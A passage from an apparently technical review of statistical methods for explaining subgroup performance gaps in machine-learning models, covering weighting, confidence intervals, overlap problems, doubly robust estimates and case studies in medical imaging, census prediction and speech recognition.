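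### No test works for every distribution

The conditional randomisation test assumes that the membership probabilities are known, but evaluators almost always have to estimate them. Shah and Peters prove that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable when V is continuous. If a test wrongly rejects conditional independence at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which independence holds, then it also rejects at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which independence fails. Such a test is no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time. This is true at any sample size, even if the variables are bounded.

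The proof works by hiding the label in V, which here is blood oxygen. Suppose a test often detects that the label depends on the subgroup given V. If we round each oxygen value to twenty decimal places and write the patient's label in the digits after that, the data barely change, so the test still rejects independence about as often. But the exact new oxygen value determines the label, so the label is now independent of the subgroup given V, and those rejections are wrong. The full proof extends the argument to tests that are sensitive to tiny changes in the data.

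The difficulty remains even when both groups contain similar patients. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2024) proves the same result for two groups of fixed size that cover the same range of V.

The theorem does not apply when V has only a few possible values. An evaluator can then test for independence separately at each value and combine the results, and valid tests with real power exist. Testing separation is therefore easier in principle than testing sufficiency, because the label has two values while the score is usually continuous. Dividing a continuous V into bands changes the hypothesis, so it doesn't fully solve the problem. If V is age and one band covers 60 to 80, one subgroup may be older than the other within that band. The test could then reject independence even if scores and labels are independent of the subgroup given exact age.

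Testing can still be useful despite the theorem, because nobody expects a patient's diagnosis to be hidden in the twentieth decimal place of an oxygen reading. But a rejection always depends on an assumption about how V relates to the other variables. For T_a, the assumption is that the evaluator has estimated the membership probabilities well. A significant T_a therefore means either that scores and labels depend on the subgroup given V, or that the estimated weights have missed part of the relationship between V and the subgroup.

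### Errors in estimation matter more than hidden digits

He and colleagues argue that the theorem's artificial distributions do not explain why conditional independence tests so often fail in practice. They trace the failures of two widely used families of tests to errors in estimating how each variable depends on V. If those errors stay fixed while the test data grow, these tests will eventually reject a true hypothesis almost every time. T_a has the same weakness, since a larger evaluation set makes bias from wrong weights look more significant.

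Shah and Peters reduce this risk by estimating both the expected performance and the membership probability at each V. Their generalised covariance measure would subtract the first from m and the second from I, then average the product of the two remainders. The bias is then at most the product of the typical errors in the two estimates, so errors of 0.1 in each contribute no more than 0.01. T_a lacks this protection because it relies on the membership probabilities alone. Subtracting expected performance also removes some noise, though in the altered scan example it would reduce the standard deviation only from 1.1 to about 1.0 points.

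The kernel tests that He and colleagues study compare people with similar values of V, so they can detect differences that change sign across V, which an average could miss. In their example, the correlation between two variables follows a sine wave and averages to zero, so a well-tuned kernel test can detect it but the generalised covariance measure can't. Tuning the test for power also made false positives from estimation errors more likely when there was little data for the estimates.

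Lee and colleagues compared several tests in simulations with ten covariates. In one scenario, the outcome was half a unit higher in one group than in the other at the same covariates. For three of the tests, the table gives the share of 500 simulations in which each test detected this difference with a sample size of 2,000. The rank test comes from *A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum* (2020).

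| Test | Bounded weights | Unbounded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kernel test | 100% | 9% |
| Weighted rank test | 100% | 69% |
| Generalised covariance measure | 93% | 70% |

The covariates overlapped less in the unbounded case, which made the problem harder for every test, but the weighted kernel test lost almost all its power. No test was best in every scenario. On superconductor data with 81 covariates, several of the weighted tests also gave too many false positives when the weights came from logistic regression, and a more flexible classifier reduced these considerably.

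These weighted tests map one group onto the other, so their results apply most closely to pairwise comparisons of subgroups. The bounded weights of T_a protect against extreme values but not against a poor estimate of the membership probabilities.

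## Estimating the weights, and groups that barely overlap

In the scan example, each membership probability is the share of patients with a given kind of scan who belong to the group. With many control variables, few patients match on all of them, so the evaluator has to estimate the probabilities with a classifier. Any errors in those estimates carry over into M_a and T_a.

### From a classifier to a confidence interval

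The evaluator starts with labelled data that the model under evaluation did not see in training, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose V and split the people at random into, say, five folds.
2. For each fold, train a classifier on the other four folds to predict A from V, and use it to predict P(A = a | V) for the people in the fold.
3. Check that the weighted population resembles subgroup a.
4. Use the predicted probabilities as weights to calculate M_a and T_a, dividing by the sum of the weights.
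5. Draw many bootstrap samples, which are samples of the same size drawn from the data with replacement, and recalculate T_a in each. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval.

Statisticians call the first two steps cross-fitting. Without them, an overfitted classifier could give probabilities near 1 to the members of subgroup a in its training data and near 0 to everyone else. The weighted population would then consist almost entirely of subgroup a, and T_a would be close to zero however badly the model performed on the subgroup.

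The classifier must give accurate probabilities of group membership, not just predict the right group. Cai and colleagues therefore train it with log loss, because the true probabilities minimise the expected log loss.

Pfohl and colleagues used gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, and chose the size of the trees by five-fold cross-validation. In their simulations, they trained the membership classifier on 50,000 people and applied it to a test set of 20,000 others. When V was the score R, they instead used only the test set, and predicted membership in each fifth of it with a classifier trained and tuned on the other four. They probably did this because a model's scores for its own training data tend to be too confident. The procedure is called nested cross-validation, because tuning the classifier requires a further split within those four fifths.

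They then drew 10,000 bootstrap samples of the test data, keeping each person's unnormalised weight the same in every sample. The resulting interval accounts for chance in who was in the test data, but not for error in the estimated weights.

In the original scan example, where T_b is truly zero, a bootstrap with fixed weights gives a standard error of about 1.02 points for 1,000 patients. If the membership probabilities come from a separate sample of 1,000 patients, the actual standard error is about 1.09 points, so the bootstrap interval is slightly too narrow. If the probabilities are the shares observed in the same 1,000 patients, the estimated weights correct for chance differences in the mix of scans. This lowers the actual standard error to about 0.94 points, so the interval is slightly too wide.

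These discrepancies are small because V has only two values. They could be much larger with a flexible classifier, many control variables and a small subgroup. Retraining the classifier in every bootstrap sample would account for this error, but it takes far more computing. All copies of a person must also stay in the same fold. Even then, the interval would not correct for a classifier that is wrong in the same way every time.

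### When the intervals are valid

Cai and colleagues proved that their estimates on the shared distribution are approximately normal in large samples, with a standard error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The estimated membership probabilities can converge more slowly than this. The proof covers a kernel smoother, which estimates the probability at each value of V from the people with nearby values, and it requires several conditions:

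- V lies within a bounded range, and no part of that range is almost empty of people.
- The membership probability stays at least some fixed distance away from 0 and 1 at every value of V.
- The membership probability and the density of V change smoothly with V.
- Expected performance in each group is bounded and almost everywhere continuous in V, and the metric does not produce extreme values too often. Accuracy cannot produce extreme values, but log loss is infinite if the model gives a score of exactly 0 to someone who has the disease.
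- The smoother averages over a narrower range of V than would be best for predicting membership.

The last condition, called undersmoothing, is hard to apply in practice. Averaging over a narrow range makes the individual probabilities noisier, but much of that noise cancels out across people, whereas the bias from averaging over a wide range does not. Cai and colleagues recommend mild but noticeable undersmoothing, and say there is no well-known, reliable way to choose the amount automatically. Cross-validation selects the settings that predict membership best, so it may smooth too much for this purpose.

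Their theory directly supports a half-sample bootstrap, which repeats the estimate on random halves of the data drawn without replacement. They recommend the ordinary bootstrap for routine use because it is simpler and gave similar results. When they moved an employment model from West Virginia to Maryland, the difference on the shared distribution was 6.3 points, with a standard error of 0.97 from the ordinary bootstrap, 1.17 from the half-sample bootstrap, and 1.13 from a formula based on the theory. For all nine terms they report in their three employment examples, the ordinary bootstrap's standard error was 14% to 31% smaller than the formula's. A gap of that size would not change the conclusion about Maryland, but it could matter for a borderline result.

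### Checking the weights

Cai and colleagues suggest checking that the average predicted probability is close to the subgroup's actual share of the data. This check is simple but can miss serious errors. Suppose a classifier in the scan example predicts a membership probability of 0.40 for easy scans and 0.65 for hard ones, when the correct values are 1/3 and 3/4. The average is still 0.5, group b's share. But hard scans make up only 52% of the weighted population, compared with 60% of group b. M_b is therefore 82% instead of 80%, and T_b is −2.0 points even though the model treats similar scans identically.

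A balance check would reveal this error. It compares the weighted population with the subgroup on each variable in V, including the variable's spread and its combinations with other variables. A calibration check would also reveal the error, since 33% of the patients with a predicted probability of 0.40 belong to group b. Neither check uses the model's performance, so the evaluator can improve the classifier before seeing T_a and has less opportunity to choose weights that give a preferred result.

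But good balance is not enough, because if an overfitted classifier gives all the weight to subgroup a, the weighted population matches the subgroup perfectly. This is another reason to predict membership only for people who were not in the classifier's training data.

### Effective sample size and extreme weights

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because a few people can dominate it. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

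n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision. In the scan example, M_b uses a weight of 1/3 for 600 patients and 3/4 for the other 400. The weights sum to 500 and their squares sum to 291.7, so the effective sample size is 500² / 291.7, or about 857, compared with 1,000 actual patients.

The loss can be much larger when the groups barely overlap. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 patients had their scans on a portable machine, and group b includes only four of those 400 but 496 of the other 600. If the evaluator weights group b to match the whole population, the inverse weights are 100 for each of the four patients with portable scans and 1.21 for each of the other 496. The effective sample size is about 25, although the group has 500 members. The four patients account for 40% of the total weight, so a single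 error among them lowers the group's weighted accuracy by ten points.

Mapping the population to group b avoids this problem, because the weights cannot exceed 1. They are 0.01 for portable scans and 0.83 for the others, and the effective sample size is about 610.

But 610 is a misleading measure of how much information the data contain about the two groups. Most of the weight in M_b belongs to members of group b, and only 18% belongs to members of group a. T_b equals the overlap-weighted difference multiplied by this 18% share, so if the model is ten points less accurate for group b on both kinds of scan, T_b is only −1.8 points. The effective sample size calculated only from people outside the subgroup is more informative, and here it is about 114.

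The same trade-off arises in research on wage gaps. *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* (Flachaire and Picard, 2025) studies a method that compares each person's wage with the average wage of similar people in both groups combined. With model performance in place of wages, the unexplained gap is the difference between the two groups' values of T. The method never divides by a membership probability, but it multiplies the overlap-weighted difference by 1 − R²_D, where R²_D is the average probability of belonging to a group among its members minus the average among everyone else. R²_D is 0.17 in the original scan example and 0.64 in the example with portable scans.

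Flachaire and Picard recommend reporting R²_D with the result. They also warn against controlling for variables that predict group membership but are irrelevant to wages. Hair length, for example, could help distinguish women from men and so reduce the apparent wage gap without explaining any of it. In a model evaluation, a patient's postcode could have the same effect if it predicts ethnicity but is unrelated to how well the model performs.

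### When the control variable reveals the subgroup

If V identifies the subgroup almost perfectly, T_a tends to zero however differently the model performs for similar people in different groups. Suppose every member of group b has a membership probability of 0.99, and the model is 40 points less accurate for them than for similar people in group a. T_b is then only −0.4 points. The gap appears to be explained, but T_b gives almost no information about whether the model is equally accurate for similar people in the two groups, because there are hardly any similar people to compare.

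Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, examine how easily a classifier can identify a person's subgroup from an image. They call this property subgroup separability, and begin with the law of total probability:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, A = a) × P(A = a | X),

where the sum runs over the subgroups. In the earlier heart attack example, X gave no information about the group, so the best subgroup-agnostic model predicted 15% for people whose true risks were 10% and 20%. If X showed with 99% certainty that a person belonged to group 2, the model would predict 19.9%. With separable groups, it therefore behaves almost like a subgroup-aware model, even though it never receives A as an input.

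Pfohl and colleagues point out that when the groups are separable, controlling for X is enough to remove performance differences, whichever causal graph produced the data. A T_a near zero then no longer supports covariate shift over the other settings.

Medical images can come close to this case. Following work by Gichoya and colleagues (2022) on recognising a patient's race from medical images, Jones and colleagues trained classifiers to predict subgroups in five datasets. The table shows some of their results. The last column is a rough calculation of how much of the overlap-weighted difference T_a would retain if V were the image. The calculation assumes that the groups are equally large and the log odds of membership are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups. The maximum is 50%, because each group makes up half the population.

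| Subgroups | Images | AUC for predicting the subgroup | Share of the difference that T_a retains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female | Retinal photographs | 0.642 | 47% |
| Lighter or darker skin | Skin photographs | 0.891 | 27% |
| White or non-White | Chest X-rays, two datasets | 0.936 and 0.951 | 20% and 17% |
| Male or female | Chest X-rays, two datasets | 0.980 and 0.986 | 11% and 9% |

Even with chest X-rays, a ten-point difference between White and non-White patients with similar images would produce a T_a of about two points, which a large evaluation could detect. But these shares may be too high, since a better classifier might separate the groups further.

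Jones and colleagues also tested how separability affects a model trained on biased labels. They relabelled 25% of the patients with disease in one group as healthy in the training data, then tested the models on the original labels. When the AUC for predicting the subgroup was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly in either group. As separability increased, accuracy fell more for the mislabelled group, while the other group was mostly unaffected, because the models had learned a separate rule for each group.

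Limited overlap is a serious problem when controlling for an image. A model can most easily learn to miss disease in one group when the image reveals who belongs to it, but that is also when weighting on the image removes most of the resulting performance gap. Weighting on the true label or the score usually avoids the problem, because neither tends to reveal the subgroup so clearly, but it tests a different hypothesis.

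### Trimming and coarser control variables

Some control variables leave many people with no counterpart in the other group. Strittmatter and Wunsch, cited by Flachaire and Picard, studied 1.7 million Swiss employees. When they used the ten variables that best explained men's wages, 55% of women in the private sector had no comparable man. A larger dataset does not necessarily help, because it allows finer distinctions between people.

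One response is trimming, which removes people whose membership probability is too close to 0 or 1. In studies of treatments, researchers often use a cutoff of 1% or 5% but have not agreed on how to choose it. In the portable-scan example, either cutoff would remove all 400 portable scans. The 496 remaining members of group b would then have equal weights, so the effective sample size would rise from 25 to 496, but the comparison would no longer cover portable scans. Flachaire and Picard point out that trimming either changes the population of interest or assumes no unexplained difference among the people removed. An evaluator who trims should therefore report the number and kind of people removed.

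Another response is to make V coarser. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) does this to estimate a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data. Users write simple yes-or-no rules, such as whether a photograph is blurry or a sentence contains the word "not", and the method weights the data on the answers rather than the raw inputs.

For example, suppose one feature affects a model's accuracy and has overlapping distributions in the old and new data. A second feature has no effect on accuracy, but is always positive in the old data and always negative in the new data. Weighting on both features fails because no old case resembles a new one on both, but weighting on the first alone works.

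In one experiment, Chen and colleagues increased the share of blurry photographs from 1% to 30%. Without weights, the estimate of one model's accuracy was wrong by 1.74 points on average. Weighting with a classifier trained on image features reduced the error to 0.53 points, and weighting on blurriness alone reduced it to 0.16. In a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the average error for one measure of accuracy was 3.0 points without weights, 3.7 with the feature classifier and 1.6 with their rules. Weighting on too much detail can therefore increase the error.

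Coarser variables can also do worse. On a dataset of toxic comments, the feature classifier had an error of 0.03 points, compared with 0.12 for the rules. The choice of rules also matters. In another language task, a single rule left an error of 16.9 points, and adding several more reduced it to 5.9. Adding the output of a feature classifier as one more rule reduced it to 0.6. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the error that reflects this trade-off. Part of the bound comes from relevant differences that the rules miss, and part from sampling error, which grows with the largest weight.

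A variable is a good candidate for removal from V if it predicts the subgroup but the model's performance does not vary with it within either group. Removing a variable that does affect performance leaves its contribution in T_a, so the evaluator should justify each removal and report the result with and without the variable.

### Doubly robust estimates

The generalised covariance measure of Shah and Peters, which also uses an estimate of performance at each value of V, can reduce the damage from poor weights. Dividing it by the subgroup's share of the population gives an improved estimate,

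T_a = average of [I − ê(V)] × [m − m̂(V)] / P(A = a).

Here ê(V) is the estimated membership probability and m̂(V) is the estimated average performance of the whole population at V. As before, m is a person's contribution to the metric and I marks membership of subgroup a. The estimate is doubly robust, meaning that it approaches the right answer in large samples if either ê or m̂ is correct.

The poor classifier from the balance check gave a T_b of −2.0 points when the true value was zero. Suppose the evaluator also estimates accuracy as 93% on easy scans and 73% on hard ones, when the true figures are 95% and 70%. The weights and the accuracy estimates are both wrong, but T_b is only −0.4 points. With the correct accuracies, T_b would be zero despite the poor weights.

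Flachaire and Picard show that the right estimate of average performance depends on the comparison. T_a requires one regression for the whole population, as in the formula above. Comparing two groups on either group's own mix requires separate regressions by group. With the wrong choice, the estimate still approaches the truth as the sample grows, but its bias shrinks too slowly, and in their simulations the confidence intervals contained the true value less often in larger samples. The regressions and the membership classifier both need cross-fitting.

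Double robustness does not fix a lack of overlap. In the portable-scan example, a separate regression for group b would have to predict the model's accuracy on portable scans from four patients, or extrapolate from the group's other scans. The formula for T_a avoids extrapolating, but it gives portable scans almost no weight. The hospital would need to collect more portable scans from group b to find out how well the model reads them.

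## What experiments with controlled comparisons have found

The earlier results about which variable explains a gap assume an ideal model and correct weights. In practice, an evaluator has a trained model and estimated weights, and usually doesn't know how the data were generated. Pfohl and colleagues therefore began with simulated data, the only case where they knew the right answer, and then turned to census records.

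### Simulations with a known answer

The simulations covered the six causal settings, plus a seventh in which the two groups barely overlap. For each setting, Pfohl and colleagues simulated 50,000 people for training and 20,000 for testing, each with one covariate, a binary label and membership in one of two groups. They trained one model on the covariate alone, one on the covariate and the group, and a separate model for each group.

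Under covariate shift, X averages −2 in one group and 0 in the other, and the log odds of a positive label are 0.5X in both. Calculated from these settings, the log loss of even the best possible model is about 0.57 in the first group and 0.66 in the second. Under label shift, half of one group and a tenth of the other have a positive label. At a threshold of 0.5, the best subgroup-agnostic model correctly classifies about 82% of the first group and 90% of the second, although its sensitivity (72%) and specificity (92%) are the same in both.

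The experiments tested whether T_a would be zero for the control variables that should explain such gaps and for no others. The table shows the general pattern for log loss with subgroup-agnostic models, where "zero" means not significantly different from zero.

| Setting | Control for X | Control for Y | Control for R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Zero | Not zero | Zero |
| Groups that barely overlap | Zero | Not zero | Zero |
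| Label shift | Not zero | Zero | Not zero |
| Outcome, presentation and complex shifts | Not zero | Not zero | Not zero |

This matches the predictions. When the model also used group membership, controlling for R gave a T_a of about zero in all seven settings, and controlling for Y no longer worked under label shift, again as predicted. Results were similar for other metrics, including AUC, sensitivity and precision, and mostly similar with the shared distribution of Cai and colleagues.

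In the simulations, giving a model each person's group improved log loss and net benefit in every setting except covariate shift and the one where groups barely overlapped. Sensitivity and specificity often moved in opposite directions, so an evaluator who looked at only one of them could have concluded that the better model was worse.

These results are good evidence that the algebra and the code are right, but they provide little evidence of how well the method detects subtle problems, because the differences between the groups were very large. Under outcome shift, for example, people with X = −2 have a 29% chance of a positive label in one group and an 88% chance in the other. Under presentation shift, a high value of X is associated with a positive label in one group and a negative label in the other. The model and the membership probabilities were also easy to estimate with a single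 covariate and 50,000 training cases. Estimation would be much harder with forty control variables and a subgroup of 300 patients.

A smaller experiment looked at selection bias, where the training data leave out some kinds of people more than others. In one version, the data included 80% of people with a positive label and 40% of those with a negative label. By Bayes' rule, a person with a true risk of 50% appears to have a risk of 67% in either group. In another version, the data included 80% of people with a negative label in both groups, but 50% of people with a positive label in one group and 25% in the other. A person with a true risk of 50% appears to have a risk of 38% in the first group and 24% in the second.

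Pfohl and colleagues tested these models on the full population, and the calibration curves matched the theory. In the first version, subgroup-aware models overstated risk but satisfied sufficiency. In the second, sufficiency failed too.

### Income and public insurance in California

The census experiments used California records from 2013 to 2018. One task was to predict whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 a year. The other was to predict whether a person aged 65 or under with an income below $30,000 had public health insurance. In the table, "Other" combines American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander people.

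| Group | People in income task | Earned over $50,000 | People in insurance task | Had public insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 412,572 | 50.4% | 236,842 | 29.9% |
| Hispanic | 313,007 | 20.0% | 317,534 | 39.3% |
| Asian | 151,163 | 44.9% | 104,642 | 28.6% |
| Black | 40,764 | 32.7% | 41,090 | 50.7% |
| Multiracial | 23,781 | 37.4% | 20,734 | 32.3% |
| Other | 8,910 | 30.4% | 8,590 | 39.7% |

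Controlling for X explained more of the performance gaps in the income task than in the insurance task. Consistent with this, adding race and ethnicity to the inputs improved predictions only slightly for income but helped nearly every group for insurance. People with similar recorded inputs therefore seem to have had different chances of public insurance depending on their group, which rules out simple covariate shift. The paper plots T_a but doesn't tabulate its values, so the comparison between the tasks is qualitative.

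The contrast may also arise because the inputs for the income task included place of birth, which can reveal a lot about a person's ethnicity. The insurance task used only cruder variables, such as citizenship and whether the person was born in the United States. Limited overlap could therefore account for part of both findings in the income task. Reporting how accurately X predicts group membership in each task would help settle this.

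With subgroup-agnostic models, sufficiency failed for nearly every group in the insurance task, but only for "Other" in the income task. These failures were probably small in practice, because the calibration curves showed only minor miscalibration in both tasks. With hundreds of thousands of people, even a small difference in risk at the same score can be statistically significant.

In the income task, adding race and ethnicity as an input did not fix the violation for the "Other" group, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model fitted this group poorly because the group made up so little of the data (0.9%, by calculation).

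Group size also affects how to read T_a. White people made up 43% of the income data, so by the earlier formula their T_a can be at most 57% of the overlap-weighted difference between them and everyone else. The limit for "Other" is 99%. Pfohl and colleagues also did not use the survey's own weights, so the results may not represent California's population.

### Employment models and their remedies

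Cai and colleagues compared whole populations instead of demographic subgroups. They also used the diagnosis to choose a remedy, then checked whether the remedy worked.

In the first case, they trained a model in West Virginia to predict whether a person had a job, and deliberately left education out of its inputs. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment, so two people with the same inputs can have different chances of having a job in the two states. The model's accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland.

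In the other two cases, Cai and colleagues trained a model on a biased sample and tested it on the general population. One sample included only people aged up to 25, and the other overrepresented that age group. The table splits each loss of accuracy, in percentage points, into the three terms of their DISDE method. It also includes two satellite image models, discussed below.

| Case | Training mix to shared distribution | Difference on the shared distribution | Shared distribution to new mix | Total loss |
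|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 | 8.42 |
| Trained only on people up to 25 | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 | 17.43 |
| Trained on too many people up to 25 | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 | 7.45 |
| Satellite images, standard training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 | 7.40 |
| Satellite images, DANN | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 | 7.03 |

In the Maryland case, three quarters of the loss remained on the shared distribution, which correctly indicated that the relationship between the inputs and employment had changed. When Cai and colleagues added education and trained a new model only in West Virginia, performance in Maryland rose to 70%. The method didn't identify education as the missing variable. Cai and colleagues knew it was missing because they had removed it, but an ordinary developer would have to guess from knowledge of the subject. Education probably made the model more accurate in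 West Virginia too, so the 70% doesn't show that the gap between the states closed.

The age cases also came out as expected. For the model trained only on young people, nearly all the drop in performance came from kinds of people who were rare or absent in the training data. Age was also the most important variable in the classifier that told the two populations apart. Cai and colleagues collected data on people of all ages and retrained the model, which raised its accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%.

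For the model trained on too many young people, they reweighted the existing data instead of collecting more, and accuracy rose from 69% to 80%. They chose reweighting because the first term was larger than in the previous case. But it was still well below the third term, which by their own guidance suggests collecting new data. The first term was also uncertain, at 2.03 points with a standard error of 0.79 from the ordinary bootstrap and 1.13 from the formula. Knowing that the training data contained people of every age was probably at least as useful as the decomposition in choosing the remedy.

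It is also odd that accuracy was 80% after reweighting a biased sample but only 73% after training on people of all ages, since both tests used the general population. Cai and colleagues don't explain this. The sizes of the improvements may depend on details of the training. The experiments also didn't test what happens when the developer chooses the wrong remedy, so they show that the suggested remedies helped, but not that the alternatives would have helped less.

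### How a learned control variable changes the answer

The satellite experiment used photographs of land and buildings, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards. It compared standard training with DANN, which trains a neural network to use features whose distribution looks the same in the old and new images. Cai and colleagues used the features from each network's second-to-last layer as V, so the two models had different control variables.

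Both models lost about seven points of accuracy on the new images. With standard training, the difference on the shared distribution was close to zero, so the change in the mix of features accounted for nearly all of the loss. With DANN, the mix of features changed much less, but 5.29 of the 7.03 points remained on the shared distribution, because the relationship between features and labels still differed between the two periods.

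Both models had the same images and labels, so this result shows that a subgroup gap can look fully explained or mostly unexplained depending on which features a network happened to learn. An evaluator who uses a model's own features as V is therefore partly measuring how the model represents people. Age or blood oxygen is easier to interpret as a control variable because it stays the same when the developer retrains the model.

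### Chest X-rays after balancing age and prevalence

Audits of real models have more often balanced groups by resampling or matching than by weighting. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) reexamined a reported racial disparity in two American datasets, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The test sets contained 38,240 and 55,262 scans, with 7% and 19% from Black patients, who were on average several years younger than the White patients.

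The models predicted 14 labels, two of which were the focus of the analysis. "No finding" means that the scan shows no disease, so a false positive on this label occurs when the model classifies a sick patient as healthy. "Pleural effusion" means fluid around the lungs. Glocker and colleagues set one threshold for all patients, with an overall false positive rate of 20%. They then resampled the test sets with replacement so that the racial groups had equal sizes, similar ages and the same prevalence of disease. The table gives the rate for Black patients minus the rate for White patients, in percentage points, calculated from the rounded rates in the paper.

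| Label and dataset | False positive gap, original | False positive gap, balanced | Sensitivity gap, original | Sensitivity gap, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding, CheXpert | +3 | 0 | +5 | +1 |
| No finding, MIMIC-CXR | +6 | +1 | +5 | +3 |
| Pleural effusion, CheXpert | −5 | −3 | −6 | −6 |
| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | −7 | −6 | −5 | −5 |

Balancing removed most of the gap in false positives for "no finding", the disparity that had raised concern about underdiagnosis. On the same scans, it barely changed the gap for pleural effusion, where the models still detected a smaller share of true cases among Black patients, so balancing does not make every gap disappear.

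The remaining gap has more than one possible explanation. In CheXpert, the model also ranked Black patients slightly less well after balancing (AUC 0.85, compared with 0.87 for White patients). In MIMIC-CXR, the AUC was 0.90 for Black patients and 0.89 for White patients, so the lower sensitivity came from lower scores at a shared threshold, not from poorer ranking. Glocker and colleagues did not balance the size or severity of the effusions, and they warn that resampling can't correct wrong labels.

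Another experiment supports the view that the test data caused much of the original disparity. When Glocker and colleagues trained a model on one dataset and tested it on the other, the gaps stayed largely the same. On the CheXpert test set, for example, the false positive rate for "no finding" among Black patients was 23% whichever dataset the model was trained on. The two training sets differed considerably in their patients and in how common each disease was, so they would be unlikely to produce the same bias in the model. However, labelling errors in the test sets could produce the same pattern.

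Resampling changed several things at once, so the audit doesn't show which of them mattered. Prevalence alone doesn't affect these rates, so the improvement for "no finding" probably came from matching ages or from a change in the mix of diseases among the sick patients.

The confidence intervals for the balanced data also look too narrow. For Black patients with pleural effusion in CheXpert, the interval for sensitivity was 68% to 74% in the original test set and 71% to 73% in the balanced one. Drawing the same scans repeatedly adds no information about these patients, so the interval should not have narrowed so much. The bootstrap probably treated copies of a scan as separate scans.

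### Speech recognition on matched recordings

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews. They began with 4,445 recordings of Black speakers and 4,372 of White speakers. Age and gender affect how well these systems work, so the researchers estimated the probability that each recording came from a Black speaker, given the speaker's age and gender and the recording's length. They then paired recordings of Black and White speakers that had nearly equal probabilities and discarded the rest, which left 2,141 recordings from each group.

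The word error rate is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. On the matched recordings, it averaged 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for White speakers. All five systems had a large gap between the two groups. The best overall, Microsoft's, had error rates of 0.27 and 0.15 for Black and White speakers respectively, and the worst, Apple's, had 0.45 and 0.23. If a transcript is useless when its error rate is above 0.5, the systems failed on 23% of the recordings of Black speakers and 1.6% of those of White speakers.

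Age, gender and length therefore can't account for this gap. The main article gives average error rates only for the matched recordings, so it doesn't show whether or how matching changed the gap.

In a second comparison, Koenecke and colleagues controlled for wording by using 206 pairs of identical phrases, five to eight words long, spoken by a Black and a White person of the same gender and about the same age. Averaged over the five systems, the error rate was 0.19 for Black speakers and 0.10 for White speakers. The absolute gap was smaller than in the first comparison, but the error rate for Black speakers was still about twice as high. Since the words were the same, the gap must have come from how people pronounced them. This comparison is more informative than the first because it points developers to the audio training data rather than to vocabulary and grammar.

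Neither matching nor weighting could have separated race from region, because all the White speakers came from California and all the Black speakers came from Washington, DC, North Carolina or New York State. Koenecke and colleagues give some evidence that dialect was the main cause of the gap in error rates. In a sample of 150 recordings, Black speakers who used more features of African American Vernacular English had higher error rates. In Rochester, New York, where Black speakers used the fewest of these features, the median error rate was 0.20, close to the 0.18 for White speakers in Sacramento.

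Other work on speech has found similar gaps. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* (2026) describes a study of home healthcare in which one of Amazon's transcription services had a median word error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for White patients. *Exploring racial and gender disparities in voice biometrics* (2022) used matched recordings to study systems that identify who is speaking. Average accuracy was 78% for White speakers, 70% for Latinx speakers, 66% for Black speakers and 61% for Asian speakers. The test of the one commercial system included only 24 people.

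### Applications in 2026

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the experiments with T_a. Pfohl and colleagues have published their code, so repeating the simulations should be easy. A more valuable test would apply the method to a medical dataset with many control variables, where the weights are hard to estimate and nobody knows the right answer in advance. Related methods have since appeared that mostly compare groups directly with each other.

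The closest method, from Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Tilted Mondrian*, is for models that return a set of possible labels instead of a single prediction. Conformal prediction can guarantee that the set contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A model can meet this guarantee for both groups and still serve one worse by giving it larger sets, since a set of eight labels is much less useful to a reviewer than a set of two. Gao and colleagues compare the groups' average set sizes after applying overlap weights, and their control variables can include the model's probabilities. They also check whether the overall gap is in the same direction as the gaps within finer categories, such as occupations. The weights fully remove the effect of occupation on the overall gap only if people with the same control variables have the same mix of occupations in both groups.

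Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, audited a product built on language models. Many American health insurers require prior authorization, a check that a treatment meets their medical guidelines before they agree to pay for it. The company's system recommends either approving a request or passing it to a human reviewer. Approval rates can differ between groups for good medical reasons, so the audit compared error rates, treating nurses' decisions as correct. It covered 7,166 cases under 27 guidelines. Because some guidelines may be harder to apply than others, the audit also used a regression that controlled for the guideline, which plays the role of V.

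The study compared error rates by sex, age, socioeconomic status and race. For most comparisons, the confidence interval for the difference lay within five percentage points of zero, a margin the authors had chosen beforehand as the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The estimated differences for race and ethnicity were small, but the samples were too small to support a conclusion. The study was a company's audit of its own product, and its main measure counted wrong approvals and unnecessary referrals as the same kind of error, so two groups could have equal error rates even if one received most of the wrong approvals and the other most of the unnecessary referrals.

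Differences in prevalence, the most obvious variable to control for, can't fully explain some performance gaps between subgroups. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, an algorithm searched for groups of patients on whom a model for detecting an enlarged heart performed unusually well or badly. Across the 15 groups it found, accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% and the prevalence of the condition from 8% to 61%. Prevalence alone can't explain the differences in accuracy, because the model's sensitivity differed significantly from its sensitivity on the remaining patients in 7 groups, and its specificity did in 10. In one group, the model flagged almost everyone, with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 2%.

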